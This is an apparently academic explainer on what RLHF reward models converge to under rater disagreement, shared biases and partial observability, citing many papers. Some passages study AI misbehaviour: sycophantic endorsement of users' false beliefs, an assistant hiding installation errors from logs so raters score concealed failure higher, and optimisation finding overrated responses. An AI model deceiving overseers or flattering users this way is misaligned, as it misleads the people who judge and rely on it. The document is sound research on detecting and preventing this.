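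With a KL penalty, the equilibrium is unique. Nash-MD, the algorithm Munos and colleagues propose, approaches it by repeatedly mixing the current policy with the reference policy and then raising the probability of responses that do well against the mixture. After T steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), so with τ = 0.1 about 80,000 steps guarantee a divergence below 0.01. This bound assumes that the preference probabilities are known and that the policy stores a separate probability for every response. In a test on text summaries, with a language model as judge, the best version of Nash-MD beat an RLHF policy 59.8 per cent of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't fair, because the two methods rely on different learned models.

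Other methods keep a score for each response but define it without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) estimates the preference probabilities with any machine learning method, computes scores from them, and adds a correction for errors in the estimates. One such score is a response's average win rate against all the others. Another, rank centrality, is the share of time a hypothetical rater spends on a response while repeatedly moving between responses, with a higher chance of moving to those that often beat the current one. A third is the closest Bradley–Terry fit to the log-odds, with every pair counted equally.

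Because these scores depend only on the preference probabilities, the sampling doesn't change their limits, as long as every pair has some chance of being compared. The methods disagree about the earlier examples, even with unlimited data:

| Method | 70% cycle, equal sampling | 70% cycle, 80% A–B | Limited-attention example, equal sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry fit | All equal | A, C, B | B, A, C |
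| Average win rate | All equal | All equal | B, A, C |
| Rank centrality | All equal | All equal | A, B, C |
| Nash equilibrium, no penalty | One third each | One third each | Always A |

The Nash policy chooses A in the last example because A beats both of the others, however narrowly. This is the right answer if B's large margin over C reflects only how easily raters can see the difference, but it may be a mistake if the margin reflects how much they care. Frauen and colleagues note that no ranking method is best by every standard. Their methods also rank a fixed list of language models, whereas a reward model must score responses that no rater has seen.

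Developers can also keep the Bradley–Terry scores and add a term for preferences the scores don't explain. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) adds a cyclic term to the log-odds and proves that, under stated constraints, the preference probabilities determine both the scores and the cyclic term. In the 70 per cent cycle, splitting the log-odds with equal weight on each pair gives scores of zero and a cyclic term of 0.847 for each pair. Developers would then know that people have strong preferences between responses with equal scores, which they can't learn from an ordinary reward model.

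## What does the fitted reward approach when raters disagree with one another?

Suppose that 60 per cent of raters give A a reward 2 higher than B, while the other 40 per cent give it a reward 4 lower. Every rater follows the Bradley–Terry model. Raters in the larger group pick A with probability σ(2) = 0.881, and those in the smaller group with probability σ(−4) = 0.018, so A's share of all judgements is

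0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 53.6 per cent.

With unlimited data, the fitted gap tends to log(0.536/0.464) = 0.14 in A's favour. But the average gap among raters is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, which favours B.

The two figures differ because σ flattens as gaps grow. If the smaller group's gap were −8, the average would fall to −2, but raters would still prefer A 52.9 per cent of the time. With the original gaps, τ = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, a policy trained on the fitted reward produces A 81 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for one trained on the average reward.

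### No single true reward

If there is also a response C, which the larger group places 2 below B and the smaller group places 4 above B, then B beats C 53.6 per cent of the time. If one Bradley–Terry reward explained the pooled choices, A would beat C 57.1 per cent of the time, but it actually does so 58.9 per cent of the time. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single Bradley–Terry model can't in general represent a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. Disagreement can also produce majority cycles, even when every rater is consistent.

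With only A and B, the data don't reveal the problem, because a population in which everyone had a gap of 0.14 would also choose A 53.6 per cent of the time. No method given one anonymous label per rater can tell these populations apart, even though their average gaps have opposite signs. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a result of this kind for noise-free choices, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to any continuous model of choice.

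The raters in the example have two true rewards, but a reward model returns only one number for each response, so its target depends on how developers combine the raters' rewards. Shirali and colleagues argue for the average, because choices determine each person's reward only up to an added constant. That constant can change which response is better if developers instead maximise the reward of the worse-off group. If both groups give B a reward of 0, the larger group gives A 2, and the smaller group gives A −4, then the lowest reward is −4 for A and 0 for B, so B is better. Adding 10 to both of the smaller group's rewards changes no choice, but the lowest reward is now 2 for A and still 0 for B, so A is better. A weighted average avoids this problem because the added constant raises the averages for A and B equally.

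Averaging still requires a common unit. If the smaller group chooses twice as carefully as the larger one, its true gap is −2 and the average becomes +0.4. We can't tell from raters' choices alone whether this is the case, because strong preferences and careful judgement can produce the same choices. Shirali and colleagues describe the choice of rule as a social and political question, since a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

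### Ordinary training as a vote

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary reward model training produces rewards that rank responses by their Borda count, provided that raters see all pairs equally often and the reward class can score each response separately. A response's Borda count is its average probability of being preferred to another response. The Borda count is an old voting rule in which each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it.

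They illustrate the consequences with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users have high incomes, and the information is worth 10 to each low-income student and −0.5 to each high-income student. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6. If users always choose what they prefer, however, a response that includes the information loses 80 per cent of its comparisons with one that omits it, and so gets the lower reward.

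The Borda order matches the order of average rewards if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. Disagreement then acts like ordinary noise. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because opinions vary far more about the grant than about other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving little weight to extreme preferences may be an advantage, since catering to people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

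Under a Borda count, raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose that three raters rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A wins 80 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 70 per cent. If the two raters who prefer B falsely rank A last, A's share falls to 60 per cent and B comes first.

As with the cycles in the previous section, the order depends on which responses developers sample. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one type of rater gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally common type gives them 3, 9 and 4. When the first two responses are sampled equally often, raising the third's share of the sample from 2 to 4 per cent makes the first response rank highest instead of the second. They also estimated rewards from the answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer option was sampled could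 alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. The problem can therefore arise with real opinions, but because these were survey options rather than chatbot responses, the figures don't measure how often it arises in RLHF.

### Majority and unanimous preferences

If the two raters' claims in the voting example were sincere, 60 per cent of raters would rank the responses A, B, C and 40 per cent would rank them B, C, A. A would be most raters' first choice and would beat each rival 60 per cent of the time. Yet with C's reward fixed at 0, the fitted rewards tend to 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B, which puts B first. This violates two standards from voting theory: a majority's first choice should win, and so should a response that a majority prefers to each rival (Condorcet consistency).

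A weaker standard, Pareto optimality, requires only that A rank above B if everyone prefers A to B. The Borda count meets this standard, but linear reward models can violate it. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a broad family of convex losses that includes the Bradley–Terry loss. The following figures adapt the paper's construction.

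Suppose responses A, B and C have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). 70 per cent of raters have weights of (1, 3) and rank them A, B, C, while the rest have weights of (−1, 0) and rank them C, B, A. With noise-free choices, the fitted weights tend to (0.58, 0). Now suppose we add a near-copy of each response, and the copy of C has features (−0.01, 0.005). Both groups prefer this copy to C, the majority by 0.005 and the minority by 0.01. The fitted weights hardly move, because the larger differences between A, B and C dominate the loss, so the copy scores about 0.006 below C.

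The mistake in this example is tiny, and the theorem doesn't bound how large such mistakes can be in practice. The theorem also depends on the restriction to linear rewards, since a class of reward functions that scored each response separately would respect the unanimous preference. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) argues that the linear setting is more realistic when responses are judged against a few written principles instead of by many people.

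Ge and colleagues show that fitting a linear reward to the majority's choice for each pair, instead of to the individual votes, reproduces the majority ranking whenever a linear reward can express it. But no linear rule that uses only majority choices always respects unanimous preferences. They therefore design a rule that never ranks a response above one that every rater prefers to it. Within that limit, and as far as a linear reward allows, the rule ranks responses by how many others each beats by majority.

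### One label for every pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF works well despite violating such basic standards because developers usually pay for only one label per pair. They assume that exactly one rater judges each pair of responses to a prompt, so every recorded preference is 0 or 1, and a response's share of wins is the share of rivals it beats. They prove that the fitted reward then ranks a response first if it beats every rival in the records, and that if the recorded preferences form a ranking, the fitted reward reproduces it.

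The assumption about cost is realistic, but the "majority" for each pair in this theorem is a single rater. Take the example where 60 per cent of raters rank the responses A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, and suppose one rater is drawn independently at random to judge each pair. A wins both of its comparisons 36 per cent of the time, B wins both of its own 40 per cent of the time, and the results form a cycle the remaining 24 per cent. So A is less likely than B to come first, even though most raters prefer it.

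The theorem also treats each prompt separately, but a neural network shares weights between prompts, so it can pool single labels from many similar prompts. Its predictions then approach the population's win rates as the data grow, and the fitted rewards again rank responses by Borda count. A response that wins all its recorded comparisons has no finite maximum likelihood estimate, so without regularisation the theorem's guarantee about the order of the rewards holds only if some gaps between rewards can be infinite.

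Xiao and colleagues themselves call the agreement with majority preferences "largely incidental", because it results from the cost of labelling. For pairs with several labels, they propose training on only the majority's choice. This satisfies all the standards above if every rater provides a complete ranking and the reward class is unrestricted. But it may need many raters. If the true split is 53.6 to 46.4, about 530 raters must judge the pair for their majority to be right 95 per cent of the time. The method would also favour A in the opening example, even though B has the higher average reward.

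### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the harm to users directly. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and assume that people choose between responses according to a Bradley–Terry model in which β multiplies the difference in utility. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it learns from unlimited comparisons, for the population that makes this ratio largest.

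The opening example fits this framework with β = 4. Let the larger group's utilities be 0.5 for A and 0 for B, and the smaller group's 0 and 1. The averages are 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, so a policy that always writes A falls short by a factor of 1.33. Other populations are worse. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

which is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.07 for β = 4 and 5.00 for β = 10.

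The Nash policy from the previous section achieves this limit. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a short proof. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

2σ(β(u − v)) − 1 ≤ 2β(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

The left-hand side is the margin by which a person prefers a response of utility u to one of utility v. Let u come from the Nash policy and v from the policy with the highest average utility. The average margin can't be negative, because no policy beats the Nash policy. Averaging the right-hand side then shows that the Nash policy's average utility is at least 4ℓ times the best possible average. The reciprocal, 1/(4ℓ), equals the limit above.

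RLHF has weaker guarantees. Gölz and colleagues prove that without a limit on the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, RLHF's distortion is at least about β for large β and at most of order β². With such a limit, it can grow exponentially in β. If developers don't draw the two responses in a pair independently, β no longer limits the distortion. These are worst cases, so they don't predict the loss for an ordinary group of users.

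The limit approaches 1 as β falls, because noisier choices reveal more about how strongly people feel. If users in the Pell Grant example chose with Bradley–Terry noise, the grant information would win 50.2 per cent of its comparisons instead of 20 per cent. Low-income students would nearly always choose it, and high-income students would often choose it because they lose little from it.

### Separate parameters for each rater

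Developers can record who supplied each label and fit a separate reward for each person. This method is consistent if every rater keeps supplying labels, but it can fail when new data come only from new raters.

Suppose raters vary in how much they like long answers but all give correctness the same reward, c = 1. Each rater judges two pairs. In the first, the responses differ only in length, so the log-odds of choosing the longer one are a, the rater's taste for length. In the second, the longer response is also the only correct one, so the log-odds are a + c. We then fit c together with a separate a for each rater.

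As the number of raters grows, the estimate of c tends to 2, twice the true value. The cause is the same as in the earlier example of responses X and Y, except that here each new rater, rather than each new response, adds one more unknown to estimate and only two labels.

Statisticians call this the incidental parameter problem, after work by Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott in 1948. More labels per rater reduce the bias. Developers can also remove it by analysing only the raters who chose the longer response exactly once. The share of these raters who chose it in the second pair is σ(c), whatever their tastes. This gives a consistent estimate of c, which all raters share, but doesn't estimate each rater's taste.

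Siththaranjan and colleagues instead estimate a distribution of rewards for each response, without identifying raters. They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some labels judge helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful response in 25.1 per cent of tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. Scoring each response pessimistically, by the bottom 1 per cent of its distribution, reduced this to 13.4 per cent but also lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent.

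The method is useful for finding responses that divide raters, but it can't recover the average reward from anonymous labels. One version, which assumes normal distributions, always gives the higher mean to whichever of two responses wins more than half of their comparisons. It would therefore still favour A in the opening example.

### Differences in reliability

Some disagreement comes from differences in care or expertise. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that all raters share one reward and that

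log-odds of A over B = reliability(x) × (r\*(A) − r\*(B)),

where x describes the rater, for example by age or education. Both the reward and the reliability are weighted sums of known features. The number of parameters stays fixed as raters join, which avoids the incidental parameter problem.

Because choices don't determine the scale of the reward, developers must fix part of the reliability function in advance, and the fitted part must not be able to reproduce the fixed part. Training alternates between adjusting the reward and adjusting the reliability, and the loss can have several local minima. The proof requires training to start close to the true values, the data to be varied, and the reward weights and reliability weights to interact only weakly. Under these conditions, the squared error in the weights shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons.

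With enough training steps, the fitted reward of a response with features φ is approximately normal around its true value, with variance φᵀJ⁻¹φ/n, where

J = I_rr − I_rs I_ss⁻¹ I_sr.

I_rr is the Fisher information about the reward weights, I_ss is the Fisher information about the reliability weights, and I_rs and I_sr describe how the two interact. The subtracted term is the information lost because developers also have to estimate reliability. In simulations with five unknown weights, nominal 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true values 95.8 per cent of the time at 200 comparisons and 95.2 per cent at 600.

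These intervals are valid only if raters share a reward. The model can fit the opening example perfectly by giving the larger group a reliability of 1, the smaller group a reliability of −2, and the pair a reward gap of 2. It can fit equally well with a reliability of −0.5 for the larger group, 1 for the smaller group, and a gap of −4. The fitted "true" reward is that of whichever group's reliability developers fix at 1, and the model treats the other group as tending to prefer the lower-reward option.

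### Labels from known types of rater

A second label from the same person reveals some of the disagreement that single labels hide. In the opening example, one rater who judges the pair twice, independently, picks A both times with probability 46.6 per cent. If everyone had a gap of 0.14, the figure would be 28.7 per cent. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs of labels to estimate how much reward gaps vary between people, and they add a correction to DPO's predicted win rate:

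σ(average gap) + ½ σ″(average gap) × variance of the gap.

The correction works best when people disagree only moderately. In the example, the average gap is −0.4, the variance is 8.64, and A actually wins 53.6 per cent of the time. The uncorrected formula predicts 40.1 per cent and the corrected one predicts 60.6 per cent.

A consistent estimate of the average reward gap is possible if one rater of each type judges every pair. Shirali and colleagues keep only the pairs on which all the raters agree. With K equally common types, the odds that the raters all choose A rather than all choose B are the product of the odds for each type, which equals e^(K × average gap). Dividing the log of these odds by K gives the average gap exactly.

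Keeping only the records on which all raters agree can waste most of the labels. If five raters represent the population in the opening example, three with a gap of 2 and two with a gap of −4, all five agree only once in about 540 attempts. Each usable record then requires about 2,700 labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types and Bradley–Terry choices, any consistent loss that depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference must discard every disagreement.

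They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF prompts with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Training on unanimous labels raised the reward model's agreement with the average reward from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent, and DPO's from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent. But the simulation redrew the three labels for each pair until they agreed, so these gains don't account for the data lost when labels that disagree are discarded.

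Developers can use all the labels by fitting a separate reward model for each type of rater and averaging the results. The average is consistent if each type's reward meets the earlier conditions and all types use the same unit of reward. Developers must know each rater's type, and must train and store several models.

Developers who also know which groups each user belongs to can give different groups different responses instead of averaging. Brodkey and colleagues train such a policy from a single comparison per user, even when groups overlap. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's size. They tested the policy by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a Nash policy that ignored groups.

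## What does the fitted reward approach when raters share the same errors?

When raters share the same error, the fitted reward converges to the wrong function. For example, if every rater likes long answers more than the designers intend, the Bradley–Terry model can still fit their choices perfectly. Developers can find disagreement between raters by asking two people the same question, but this doesn't expose an error that all raters make.

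### A bias that the model fits exactly

So far, r\* has stood for the reward that generates raters' choices. In this section it stands for the intended reward, and b is a bias that all raters share. The reward that generates the choices is therefore r\* + b, and

p\*(A over B) = σ([r\*(A) + b(A)] − [r\*(B) + b(B)]).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with r\* + b in place of r\*. If the argument's other six conditions hold for r\* + b, the fitted reward converges to that sum, up to a constant for each prompt. A bias that adds the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes only that constant, so bias matters only when it differs between responses to the same prompt.

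Suppose B's true reward is 1 higher than A's, but A is longer and the raters' preference for length adds 1.5 to the reward they assign it. As data grow, the fitted gap approaches 0.5 in A's favour. Raters pick A 62.2 per cent of the time, whereas unbiased raters would pick it 26.9 per cent of the time. The standard error of the fitted gap falls from 0.21 after 100 judgements to 0.021 after 10,000, so more data make the estimate more precise without correcting the bias. A majority of judgements favour B by chance in 13 per cent of samples of ten, but in less than 1 per cent of samples of 100.

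The statistical checks discussed so far can't detect this bias. The log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, because r\* + b gives each response a single score. The reward model reaches the highest possible accuracy on held-out judgements, and its confidence intervals contain the differences in r\* + b between responses at the stated rate.

A shared bias can even make raters agree more. Two unbiased raters would agree about A and B 61 per cent of the time, but if the taste for length added 3 to A's reward, they would agree 79 per cent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that shared working conditions may bias raters in the same direction, and that quality control based on agreement doesn't remove such a bias. For example, a tight time limit might lead every rater to skim.

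Developers can learn only the sum of the true reward r\* and the shared bias b from raters' choices. Any function u could be the true reward, because a bias equal to the fitted limit minus u would explain the data perfectly. Even unlimited comparisons can't rule out u unless developers restrict what b can be or get information from elsewhere.

### Random mistakes

The Bradley–Terry model already allows for independent errors in how raters perceive rewards, so these errors don't change the limit. Other random mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button, pull the fitted gap towards zero. The table shows the effect of each kind of mistake when B is better than A by 1:

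| Kind of mistake | Share choosing B | Limit of the fitted gap, B minus A |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors of perception only | 73.1% | 1 |
| Also, one judgement in five is a coin toss | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| Instead, a shared taste for length adds 1.5 to A | 37.8% | −0.5 |

Random judgements shrink large reward gaps more than small ones, so the Bradley–Terry model no longer holds exactly. If 20% of judgements are random, for example, a gap of 4 falls to 2.05. The better response still gets the higher reward as long as some judgements are careful, whereas a shared bias can reverse the order. Recruiting more raters averages out individual differences in how much they favour length, but it doesn't remove their average preference for it.

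### Evidence of shared biases

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence that people tend to prefer longer responses. In 2023, Saito and colleagues found a positive correlation between length and preference in HH-RLHF. In 2024, Li and colleagues found that controlling for length substantially reorders language model rankings based on crowdsourced votes. These correlations don't prove that raters are biased, because longer answers may contain more useful information.

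The evidence is more direct for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied belief even when it is wrong. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of human preference. The effect remained after they controlled for truthfulness and other qualities, so it is less likely that raters preferred these responses only because they were better.

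Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how such a bias enters the reward. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they pair every response that endorses the belief with every response that corrects it. They then average, across these pairs, the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsement. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and data are unlimited, endorsements get a higher average reward than corrections exactly when this average is positive.

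An endorsement can win most of its comparisons with corrections and still have a lower reward than the corrections' average. For example, it might beat nine corrections 60 per cent of the time each, but a tenth, especially clear correction only 1 per cent of the time. Its average log-odds of winning are then (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10 = −0.09, so its reward is below the corrections' average.

If the Bradley–Terry model doesn't hold, the average reward gap is at least

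average log-odds − ε/(δ(1 − δ)),

where ε is the model's average error in the choice probabilities for these pairs, and all the true and fitted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, average log-odds above 0.22 guarantee that the reward favours endorsement.

Raters may favour responses that agree with the user, whichever side the user takes, so including both sides of a debate in the data doesn't cancel this bias. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find such responses more supportive or may share the user's misconception. They conjecture that, if shared misconceptions are an important cause, the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, but they don't test this.

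Researchers tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. This doesn't measure b directly, because a reward model may also favour a false answer because it doesn't know the correct one.

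*One Bias After Another* (2026) found statistically significant sycophancy in all five reward models it tested, though the four newer models did substantially better than the older one. The difference could come from better preference data or from more capable networks.

Reward models can also have biases that raters lack. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) varied features such as length while trying to keep the rest of the response the same, and found that the model's preference conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4 per cent of evaluations. The paper traced these biases to patterns in the training data. More varied comparisons could correct a model that rewards a feature only because it correlated with what raters preferred, but they can't correct a preference that the raters themselves have.

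### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters may also share an error because they all lack the same information. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study raters who see an incomplete record of a system's actions. Each rater forms beliefs about what happened and chooses according to the expected return under those beliefs, with Bradley–Terry noise. If the same actions always produce the same record, ordinary training with unlimited data learns this expected return, so the bias b is the expected return minus the actual return.

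One of their examples is an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the rater reads. In the illustrative figures below, a rater who sees nothing about the installation in the log believes there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure and a 90 per cent chance that the assistant never tried:

| What happened | What the log shows | Intended reward | Apparent reward |
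|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt | Nothing | 0 | −0.2 |
| Failure with the error shown | An error | −1 | −1 |
| Failure with the error hidden | Nothing | −2 | −0.2 |

The fitted reward scores a hidden failure 0.8 higher than a visible one, although the hidden failure's true reward is 1 lower. More suspicious raters would correct this ranking. But if they believed that 60 per cent of empty logs concealed a failure, the apparent reward for an empty log would be −1.2, and an assistant that honestly made no attempt would score below one that tried and visibly failed.

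Even if developers know the raters' beliefs exactly and build them into the loss, unlimited comparisons of the logs in the original example can't identify the intended rewards. With the reward for a visible failure fixed at −1, the comparisons determine only that 0.1 times the reward for a hidden failure plus 0.9 times the reward for no attempt equals −0.2. The intended rewards of −2 and 0 satisfy this equation, but so do 7 and −1, which make hiding a failure the best outcome.

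Lang and colleagues prove that the problem always takes this form. Apart from a constant, the remaining ambiguity consists of every change to the returns that averages to zero under the raters' beliefs for each possible record, provided some reward function can produce that change. This last requirement can remove the ambiguity, because a return is the sum of rewards for individual states, so changing the reward for one state changes the returns of many sequences. It does so in their other main example, where the assistant can choose to print a long log, but not in the example with hidden errors.

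When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. Lang and colleagues also tested both examples with simulated raters, using two settings for each. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that modelled the raters' beliefs found it in three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. The method would be much harder to use with real people, because developers would have to know what each rater believes after seeing each record.

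The reward model may also lack information about what happened. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that must infer hidden facts, such as a user's goals, using an imperfect model of how they change (a dynamics model). Its error bound includes one term that vanishes as comparisons accumulate and another that depends on the dynamics model's accuracy. If the dynamics model stays fixed, more comparisons don't reduce the second term.

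### What a choice expresses

Raters can understand everything they see and still answer a different question from the one developers intend. Researchers usually assume that people comparing two short segments of an agent's behaviour prefer the one with the higher summed reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that people instead prefer the segment with lower regret, meaning the one that comes closer to the best possible behaviour.

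Suppose an agent is five steps from its goal and each step costs 1. In one segment it moves two steps towards the goal, and in another it moves two steps away. Both segments have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because the second leaves the agent seven steps from the goal instead of three. With Bradley–Terry noise, the regret model predicts that 98 per cent of people prefer the first.

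To compare the regret and summed-reward models, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards expressed in dollars. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move had a small cost. After excluding people who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these preferences better, with an average held-out loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing.

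They then fitted a reward with each model and computed the best policy for it. With about 18 to 91 training preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often. With about 181 or more, both models always led to near-optimal behaviour, though the regret model usually scored slightly higher. A model that describes people less accurately can therefore be harmless in practice.

A short calculation shows one way this can happen. When actions have predictable results,

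−regret = summed reward + value of the final state − value of the starting state,

where a state's value is the best total reward obtainable from it. If people choose by regret but developers assume summed reward, a sufficiently flexible reward model learns the intended reward plus the change in value at each step. This is potential shaping, so the bias doesn't change the best policy, however large it is.

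The calculation ignores any constant added to the reward at every step, which comparisons between segments of equal length can't determine. Adding 2 per step leaves the summed-reward model's predicted choices unchanged, but it changes a reward of −1 per step to +1, so the agent would do best by never reaching its goal. Knox and colleagues had to add a fix for this. They also collected a second set of comparisons solely to help the summed-reward model, which had done worse than random behaviour without them. The two models' similar final performance therefore depended on choosing the comparisons well and on collecting many of them.

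For language models, this disagreement matters mainly in training over several steps. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) notes that the differences between these preference models largely disappear when raters compare single responses.

### Changing how raters choose

Instead of looking for a better model of raters, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make raters behave more like the model. They used a similar delivery game and compared each intervention with a control group:

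| Intervention | Target model | Choices closer to the target? | Better learned rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each segment's summed reward or regret | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train raters on the same task | Summed reward | Yes | No, worse |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train raters on a different task | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | No clear change | Yes |
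| Reword the question | Summed reward | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Developers can't display the numbers in ordinary training, because they would already need to know the reward. The other interventions are practical, but each group had only nine or ten people. In two cases the learned rewards improved without a significant change in people's choices, and that improvement could be due to chance.

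Training people to use summed reward brought their choices closer to that model but produced worse fitted rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limited information in summed-reward choices. They also tried rewording the question when actions had random results, asking which path people would prefer to start with. They hoped this would direct attention to expected outcomes, but the only significant shift was towards the regret model.

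### When a small error in the model matters

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies rewards learned from demonstrations, where a person performs a task, instead of from comparisons. It proves that an arbitrarily small difference between the assumed and actual behaviour can cause a very large error in the reward. The proof constructs a hypothetical person whose behaviour departs from the model only at the exact actions in the dataset, which is unlikely in practice.

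Their positive result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least a fixed amount, c, as the reward parameters change. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between actual and assumed behaviour.

In simulations with short-sighted or overconfident demonstrators, small differences in behaviour were accompanied by small errors in the reward. The same was true in a Moon-landing game that used a model of human behaviour built from ten people's play.

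A similar bound holds for comparisons if rewards are bounded and coverage is adequate, because the Bradley–Terry loss is curved. But the bound still allows large errors when the bias is large. In the example where raters favor length, the biased and unbiased choices have a KL divergence of only 0.27, but the squared error in the gap is 2.25. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that wrongly assuming people are noisily rational harmed reward learning far more than the irrationality itself did. A learner with the correct model of a person's irrationality could still learn much about the reward.

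A small bias shared by raters can reverse a close comparison. If B's true reward is 0.05 higher than A's and the bias adds 0.1 to A, the fitted reward ranks A first, however many judgements developers collect.

### Measuring the bias

Developers can measure a bias on responses whose relative quality they already know. For example, they can pad an answer with sentences that add nothing and ask raters to compare it with the original. If the padding adds 1.5 to the apparent reward, raters prefer the padded answer 81.8 per cent of the time, and developers need about 2,600 judgements to estimate the bias to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. Subtracting 1.5 from A's fitted advantage of 0.5 then correctly gives B an advantage of 1. This correction works only if length has the same effect on A as on the padded answers. For mathematics and programming, proof checkers and software tests can establish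 which responses are correct.

Better-informed raters can reveal what ordinary raters miss. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgements of partial records with a few expensive judgements of complete ones. The difference between the rewards fitted to each set estimates the bias caused by missing information, but not any bias that both sets share. They also suggest letting raters ask the AI system about what they can't see, but nobody yet knows how to ensure that its answers reflect the information it has.

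Changing the labelling conditions provides weaker evidence. If raters choose differently when they have more time, or when someone else wrote the prompt, at least one set of conditions biases their choices or changes what they are judging. The comparison doesn't show which conditions produce choices closer to the intended reward.

Developers can't judge a correction by its accuracy on ordinary preference data, because the test labels contain the same bias. In the example, the intended reward, which ranks B first, matches only 37.8 per cent of judgements, while the biased reward matches 62.2 per cent. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Bu and colleagues (2025) on two methods of reducing the influence of length. Both methods lowered accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer response. Some of these failures may be successful corrections,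 but others may have occurred on prompts where users needed a detailed answer. To tell them apart, developers must first decide when they want length to count.

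## Does an accurate reward model ensure a good policy?

Most of the guarantees so far bound the average error of the fitted reward on the kinds of comparison that developers collect. Training the policy then shifts it towards high-scoring responses, including any that the reward model overrates, and a low average error doesn't limit the harm those responses can do.

### A rare mistake that optimisation finds

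Suppose a reward model scores every response to a prompt correctly except one, which the language model writes once in a million attempts. That response has a true reward of −5, but the reward model gives it 5, an error of 10. This adds 10² × 0.000001 = 0.0001 to the mean squared error. If developers collect 100,000 comparisons for this prompt, containing 200,000 responses, there is an 82 per cent chance that no rater sees the bad response.

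The harm depends on how hard developers search for high scores. Suppose the bad response is the only one that scores above 3. If developers generate 16 responses and keep the one with the highest score, they keep the bad response about once in 62,500 attempts. If they generate a million, they keep it 63 per cent of the time.

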